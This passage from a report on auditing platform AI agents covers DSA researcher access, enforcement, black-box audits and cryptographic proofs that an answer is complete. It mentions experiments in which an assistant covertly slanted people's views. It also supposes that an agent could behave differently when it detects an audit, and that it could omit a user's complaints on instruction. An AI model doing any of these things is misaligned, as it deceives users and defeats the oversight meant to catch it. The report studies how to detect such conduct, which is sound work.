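A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which described social media more favorably to half of them than to the others. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times as much as in the hidden campaign, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. In the book experiment, people had to make a choice during the conversation, and hidden persuasion changed many of their choices.

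Auditors can measure a chatbot's answers much more easily than the effect of those answers on opinion. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of people and two months to detect a tiny shift. An auditor would probably have found the slant in an afternoon by asking the same chatbot directly about basic income from accounts with opposite views, though a random sample of ordinary conversations would rarely have included that slant.

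### Researchers' access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One way, under Article 40(12), is to apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see on the service. Researchers at non-profit organisations also qualify for this access.

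Only "vetted" researchers can use Article 40(4), which covers non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests and disclose their funding. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described this route as open only to academic institutions. The DSA's definition of a research organisation also includes other non-profit bodies whose main purpose is research. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, reports that the organisation applied in October 2025, in the first week the rules took effect.

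The procedure has four main steps:

1. The researchers specify the data and explain how they will help to study a *systemic risk*, such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. They also have to show that they can't get the data elsewhere and can keep them secure.
2. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. The coordinator in their own country can assess the application, but the one where the platform is based decides. For most platforms, that is Ireland's.
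3. If the coordinator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each, and progress has been slow. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews. But according to Weller's keynote later that month, no coordinator had approved any Article 40(4) request. AlgorithmWatch wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search, which Google could probably answer from its own records.

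Whether Article 40 covers an AI assistant depends on the service it belongs to. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission in April 2026 to examine AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode under the DSA. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with its new duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

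ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The same reasoning could cover an agent that answers questions inside a designated shop or social network. It would not cover Joule, SAP's agent for business customers, or any independent assistant below the designation threshold.

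People's conversations with an agent are not public, so researchers would normally need to use Article 40(4) to get them from the company. They could also request the company's own tests. Platforms constantly compare versions of a feature on different groups of users, and researchers asked for access to such tests when the rules were being written. If a company had found that one version of its agent omitted twice as many complaints and released it anyway, the results would be better evidence than outsiders could get by questioning the agent. The researchers would have to link the omissions to a systemic risk, such as a risk to consumer protection or to people's control over their data, so one missing kettle order would not be enough.

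### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission's first cases about researchers' access concern public data. When AlgorithmWatch filed its request in autumn 2025, it complained that it had been waiting months for sanctions against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms prohibited them from collecting public data independently, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

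In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that burdensome procedures at TikTok and at Meta's Facebook and Instagram often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can reply or offer changes before the Commission decides whether they broke the law, and a confirmed breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

According to Bruns, platforms still disagreed in September 2026 about what counts as public data, and some were slow to answer researchers. The fine against X suggests that the Commission will enforce the simpler of the two routes, though the fine came two years after the investigation began. It gives little indication of how a dispute over an agent's logs would end.

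### What a black-box audit cannot establish

A black-box audit can prove that an agent treats two cases differently, but it can't prove that an agent never does. Imagine two agents that give identical answers except to users who mention a lawsuit. An auditor who never mentions one can't tell them apart, however many other questions they ask. If the difference affects one question in 10,000, an audit with 1,000 random questions will probably miss it:

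0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The auditor can improve the odds of finding withholding or distortion by deliberately choosing sensitive questions, if they guess the right ones. But if they find none, they still learn little about the questions nobody thought of.

Systems may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests, and an AI agent could do it by design or as an unintended result of its training. A good score on a test the platform knew about is therefore weaker evidence than a similar score from a test run through ordinary accounts. Donated data help because the conversations took place before anyone planned to audit them.

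Audits also go out of date, because platforms can change their agents without notice. Asking the same small set of questions every week would catch a sudden change more reliably than one large audit a year.

Auditors can rarely tell from an AI agent's outputs alone whether the platform omitted records deliberately or by mistake. Users are entitled to the missing records either way, but a regulator may need to know the cause to decide how large a fine should be and what the platform has to fix.

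### Privacy and trade secrets

Platforms objected to Article 40 while the EU was drafting the article's detailed rules. According to Bruns, they said that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly and should be accountable for any mishandling. Part of this is fair, because a leak of chat histories from a university harms users as much as a leak from a platform.

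Critics reply that the same companies regularly sell such data. That is inconsistent, but it doesn't make a leak less harmful. A better answer is that vetted researchers must assess the privacy risks in advance, plan how they will store the data and meet recognised security standards. Many audits also don't need the content of anyone's messages. To measure omissions, the platform could report how many complaints it holds for each account and how many its agent listed, although someone would have to check the numbers.

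Donated data require more care because they may include friends' messages. Auditors can ask volunteers for their order records instead of their conversations, or have software remove other people's names before the data leave the volunteer's device.

The trade secret objection is strongest for filters that detect fraud, since publishing their rules would help fraudsters. It is much weaker for an instruction not to mention complaints, which would be of little use to a competitor. An auditor can also read the instructions under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the finding, such as that the platform instructs its agent to omit a category of records.

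Test accounts and paired questions show auditors only what an ordinary customer could see, so trade secrets are no reason to forbid them. Platforms can reasonably object to fake accounts that post fake reviews or overload their servers, but an auditor who places a few orders through a test account and asks the platform's agent about them does neither.

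## Technical proof that an answer is complete

Spot checks and outside audits can catch an agent leaving records out, but neither can show that it returned everything. A platform could supply evidence that an answer is complete as a short calculation that the user's own software repeats. Browsers and messaging apps already use this method to check other kinds of data.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

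A *hash function* turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who keeps the hash of a file can therefore tell later whether the file has changed.

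A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of many records into one. Suppose a shopper has four orders, A, B, C and D. The platform hashes each order, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes the pairs:

left = hash(hash(A), hash(B))

right = hash(hash(C), hash(D))

root = hash(left, right)

Changing any order changes the *root*. To prove that order C is in the tree, the platform sends C, hash(D) and "left". The user's software hashes C, combines the result with hash(D) to get "right", combines "left" and "right", and compares the result with the root. It doesn't need the other three orders. *RFC 9162*, a specification for logging website certificates, also puts a different byte in front of records than in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

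Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A million records is slightly fewer than 2²⁰, so the proof needs 20 hashes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

For the shopper with 12,000 records, 14 hashes (448 bytes) are enough. Checking them takes almost no time. *Overlay Indexes* (2019) tested a similar tree of a million items, where proofs had up to 23 nodes and software checked each proof in about 0.1 milliseconds.

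### Proving that nothing is missing

A proof for order C shows that C is genuine, but the platform could still be holding back order D. To rule that out, it has to sort the records before building the tree, for example by category and then by date. A request would then work like this:

1. Every night, the platform sorts the user's records, builds the tree and signs the root with the date. The user's software saves the signed root, which commits the platform to that set of records.
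2. The user asks the agent for all complaints from 2024.
3. The platform sends the twelve complaints it finds, the records immediately before and after them in the tree, and the hashes needed for the proof. The user's software receives these as data that have not passed through the model.
4. The software recomputes the root and compares it with the saved one. It also checks that the 14 records are in consecutive positions.

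If the first of the 14 complaints is from December 2023 and the last is from January 2025, the tree cannot contain a thirteenth complaint from 2024. The proof needs at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes, however many complaints there are. The platform can prove an answer of "none" in the same way, by returning the two neighbouring records that a match would fall between, as *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) explains. If the records were not sorted, the platform would have to hand over the whole collection to prove that one item was absent. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) addresses this problem for certificate logs.

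The platform has to build the tree before it sees the question, or it could include only the records it wanted to show. The checking software should come from someone else, since the platform's own app could display a green tick whatever the result. Someone with a full copy of the tree also has to confirm that it is sorted, because otherwise the platform could hide a complaint by filing it among the searches.

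The neighbouring records can cause a privacy problem if they belong to another customer. *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (2018), a survey of such methods, describes a fix in which the data's owner adds a fictitious record at each end. A platform could give each user a separate tree with two such fictitious records.

### Records that never enter the tree

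The proof covers only the records the platform committed to the tree. Suppose its engineers never connected the complaints database, so 600 of the 12,000 records are missing. The root would still match, and the platform could attach a valid proof to the answer "You have made no complaints."

*Signed receipts* narrow this gap. When the user sends a complaint, the platform would return a signed statement containing the complaint's hash, the time, and a promise to add it to the tree within, say, 24 hours. If the platform later proves that its tree has no such complaint, the user can show a regulator two signed statements that contradict each other. The platform may have had a lawful reason to delete the complaint, so it would need to record each deletion and its date in the tree.

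Website certificates already come with such receipts. A certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, and the companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs. A log can immediately return a signed receipt that promises to add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that important logs have missed that deadline several times. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes similar signed promises for changes to people's encryption keys.

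Browsers generally reject certificates that lack receipts (McPherrin, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*), so issuers have a strong reason to get them. A shopper has no such leverage over a platform that gives no receipt for a complaint, so the law would probably have to require receipts.

Receipts work best for data that users provide, because users know when they have sent something. Receipts could also cover some observed data. For example, a browser could collect one for every page view, and 12,000 receipts of 200 bytes each would take up only 2.4 megabytes. But the platform would decide which of its observations to acknowledge with a receipt.

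It is much harder to prove that an answer includes all inferred data. A platform can label a customer "likely to return goods" when the customer has done nothing to prompt it, and nobody outside the company knows that a receipt is due. A rule could require a receipt whenever the platform uses a label in a way the customer can see, such as refusing free delivery. The receipt would contain a hash of the data behind the decision, and the platform would have to produce those data if the customer challenged it. The rule would not cover labels that never lead to a visible decision.

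### A complete list with a misleading summary

A hash matches only if every character is the same. If the model turns a price of €24.99 into "about €25", the check fails, so the records have to reach the user's software separately from the model's text. The check then covers the records but not the model's summary of them.

Software can check parts of the summary by recounting the orders, adding up the prices and testing the claim "you have never complained" against the tree. It can't judge whether the wording is fair. An agent could cite record numbers for each sentence, which would make the summary easier for a person to check. But if the agent cited only the three mildest complaints, the summary would still pass an automatic test that the cited records exist.

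### Showing which software is running

*Hardware attestation* lets a user's device check what program a server is running. The program runs in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of the machine designed so that the server's operator cannot read or change it. The chip hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with one published for code that outsiders can inspect.

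AI companies mostly use attestation to keep prompts private. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a phone first gets an anonymous credential showing that it runs the real WhatsApp. The phone then connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta, and checks the server's attestation before opening the session. Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 and has since extended it to Google's data centres (Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). In September 2026, Google added persistent memory to its own version (Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*), so these systems are beginning to hold the kind of record that people might request.

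For a platform agent, attestation could show that the published program was running, including its output filter. If the chip also hashed the operator's instructions, an inspector could confirm that they included no order to skip complaints. But the signature doesn't cover instructions that the program loads later, or a database outside the protected area. If that database supplies only 11,400 of 12,000 records, the answer will be incomplete even though the attestation is valid.

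Attestation is also weakest against whoever has physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel system, and could then forge attestations for software running with no protection. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope for their chips' protections. That is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a cloud company it trusts, but much less reassuring for a shopper, because the platform they want to check may own the servers. Running the agent in another company's data centre would reduce this risk.

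Software mistakes can also undermine attestation. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and found eight serious flaws, each of which let a server pass the check even though the chip had not measured everything. The post is hostile to the whole approach, but the flaw it describes is the one that would matter for an agent's hidden instructions.

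*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a researcher who planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs AI models only in protected hardware (TEEs). A valid attestation doesn't prove that a whole service is safe, though the hardware itself may not have failed, since the secrets might have leaked elsewhere.

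### Proving what the agent answered

Anyone can fake a screenshot, so a platform could deny that its agent ever gave a particular answer. The platform could remove this doubt by digitally signing each answer together with the question and the time. Signing would cost the platform very little, and the user could check the signature years later.

If the platform refuses, a *notarised transcript* is a possible substitute. An ordinary encrypted web session doesn't prove to outsiders what the site sent, because the user's computer holds the same secret keys as the site and could have forged the record. In a notarised session, a third party, the notary, holds a share of the keys, so the user can't forge the site's side alone. TLSNotary, an open-source project, does this without the notary needing to read the conversation. A regulator would still have to trust that the user and the notary had not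 colluded.

A transcript shows what the interface returned, but not whether the answer was true. It is most useful alongside a receipt. For example, a platform would find it difficult to explain why it had signed both a receipt for a user's complaint and an answer saying "You have made no complaints."

### What existing systems cost and how they fail

Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs, began in 2013 after hackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created hundreds of false certificates. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, was spending close to seven figures a year on cloud services for its older logs. Aas reports that programs trying to read an entire log sometimes overloaded it. A newer design stores the log as ordinary files. McPherrin cites an estimate that one such log, running on a single server, costs about $10,000 a year.

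The best-known recent failure was in monitoring, not in the mathematics. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without permission. All of them appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare sells alerts about this problem to other companies, but it didn't notice the certificates until outsiders reported them in September 2025. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its system didn't send alerts for numerical addresses and sent too many other alerts to review. It also calls the discovery lucky, because much of the software that uses such certificates doesn't require logging. If a company with its own monitoring team can miss twelve entries for a year and a half, ordinary users will need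 software that checks every answer automatically.

*Key transparency* in messaging apps is a closer model for a platform agent because the server proves its answers. Before sending an encrypted message, an app asks the company's server for the recipient's public key. A dishonest server could return its own key and read the message. WhatsApp's server therefore includes a proof that ties the key to a public root, as a WhatsApp white paper explains. Messenger followed in November 2025, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), and Signal followed in August 2026.

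A server could still cheat by showing different roots to different people (a *split view*). Signal's app guards against this by requiring recent signatures from three auditors (Signal itself, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits). Trail of Bits (2026), which does the work unpaid, says that a malicious server could maintain a split view for at most a week before users saw warnings. The auditors never see phone numbers or keys in readable form. A platform's tree would need similar protection, because anyone could otherwise guess a short record such as "expecting a baby", hash it and look for a match.

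The auditors confirm that everyone sees the same directory, but they can't tell whether an entry is right. Yen (2026) explains in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* that each user's app has to check its own entry regularly. For personal data, the equivalent check is for users to compare the tree with their receipts.

Auditing at this scale is not simple. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes an incident at WhatsApp in which updates stopped, the backlog grew, and the proofs became six times their normal size, more than Cloudflare's auditing system was set up to handle. The paper attributes the shortage of auditors to competing designs, a lack of expertise and the cost of working at this scale.

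### Does any platform prove its answers about personal data?

Bluesky comes close to offering proof that an answer is complete for public posts. The social network runs on the AT Protocol, which keeps each account's public records in a sorted Merkle tree with a signed root, as atproto's *Repository* describes. Anyone can download the full set. Bluesky's *com.atproto.sync.getRecord* documents a function that returns the data needed to prove that a particular record does or does not exist.

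This is useful for portability, because someone moving their account can check that every public record arrived. It is much less useful for access, because the tree contains only what the account has published, not private records or anything the company has inferred. Photos and videos are stored separately, with only their hashes in the records. *AT Repo*, a draft standard (Holmgren and Newbold, 2026), also specifies that the tree must not reveal deleted content. That protects people who regret a post, but the current tree can't show whether a record was removed last week. A user who had saved an older signed root and the proof for that record could show that it was once in the tree.

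The certificate logs, messaging directories and attested AI services all address narrower questions than what data a platform holds about a person. There seems to be no well-known case of a platform proving that its reply to an access request was complete, although a small service could do so without attracting much attention.

### Why a raw export should come first

The simpler remedy is to require a raw export beside every platform agent. For one person's account, it catches nearly everything that a Merkle proof would:

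| What went wrong | Raw export | Merkle proof | Signed receipts | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's search stopped after 25 records | Caught | Caught | Caught if the user has a receipt for a missing record | Caught only if an inspector finds the limit in the code |
| An instruction hid all complaints | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught only if the chip hashed the instruction |
| The complaints are in neither the export nor the tree | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
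| An inferred label is in neither the export nor the tree | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless a visible decision triggers a receipt | Missed |
| The summary played down twelve complaints | Caught by reading them | Caught by reading them | Missed | Missed |

Browsers need short proofs because a certificate log can be several terabytes. A person's records are far smaller. If the shopper's 12,000 records average 500 bytes, the whole file is 6 megabytes, about the size of one or two phone photos. Downloading it is easier than verifying a separate proof for every answer. Proofs make more sense for a company with hundreds of millions of records, or for an employee who is allowed to see only some of them.

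Storing the hashes would not be a serious obstacle for a large platform. A tree needs about two hashes, or 64 bytes, per record. For 45 million users with 12,000 records each, that comes to:

45,000,000 × 12,000 × 64 bytes ≈ 35 terabytes

Finding every database that holds personal data, connecting it and keeping the tree up to date takes the most work. A platform has to do most of the same work to produce a complete export, which the GDPR already requires. A platform that hasn't done this work would only prove that its answers match an incomplete list.

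Once the export exists, the platform can sign its root hash with almost no extra work. The user's software can recompute the hash from the full file without separate proofs, and the platform can't later dispute which records it supplied. Receipts for complaints, cancellations and deletion requests would be the most useful addition, because they can reveal that the export omits an entire database. Attestation is a poor substitute for signed roots or receipts, since it requires special hardware and still can't show that the agent received all the records.
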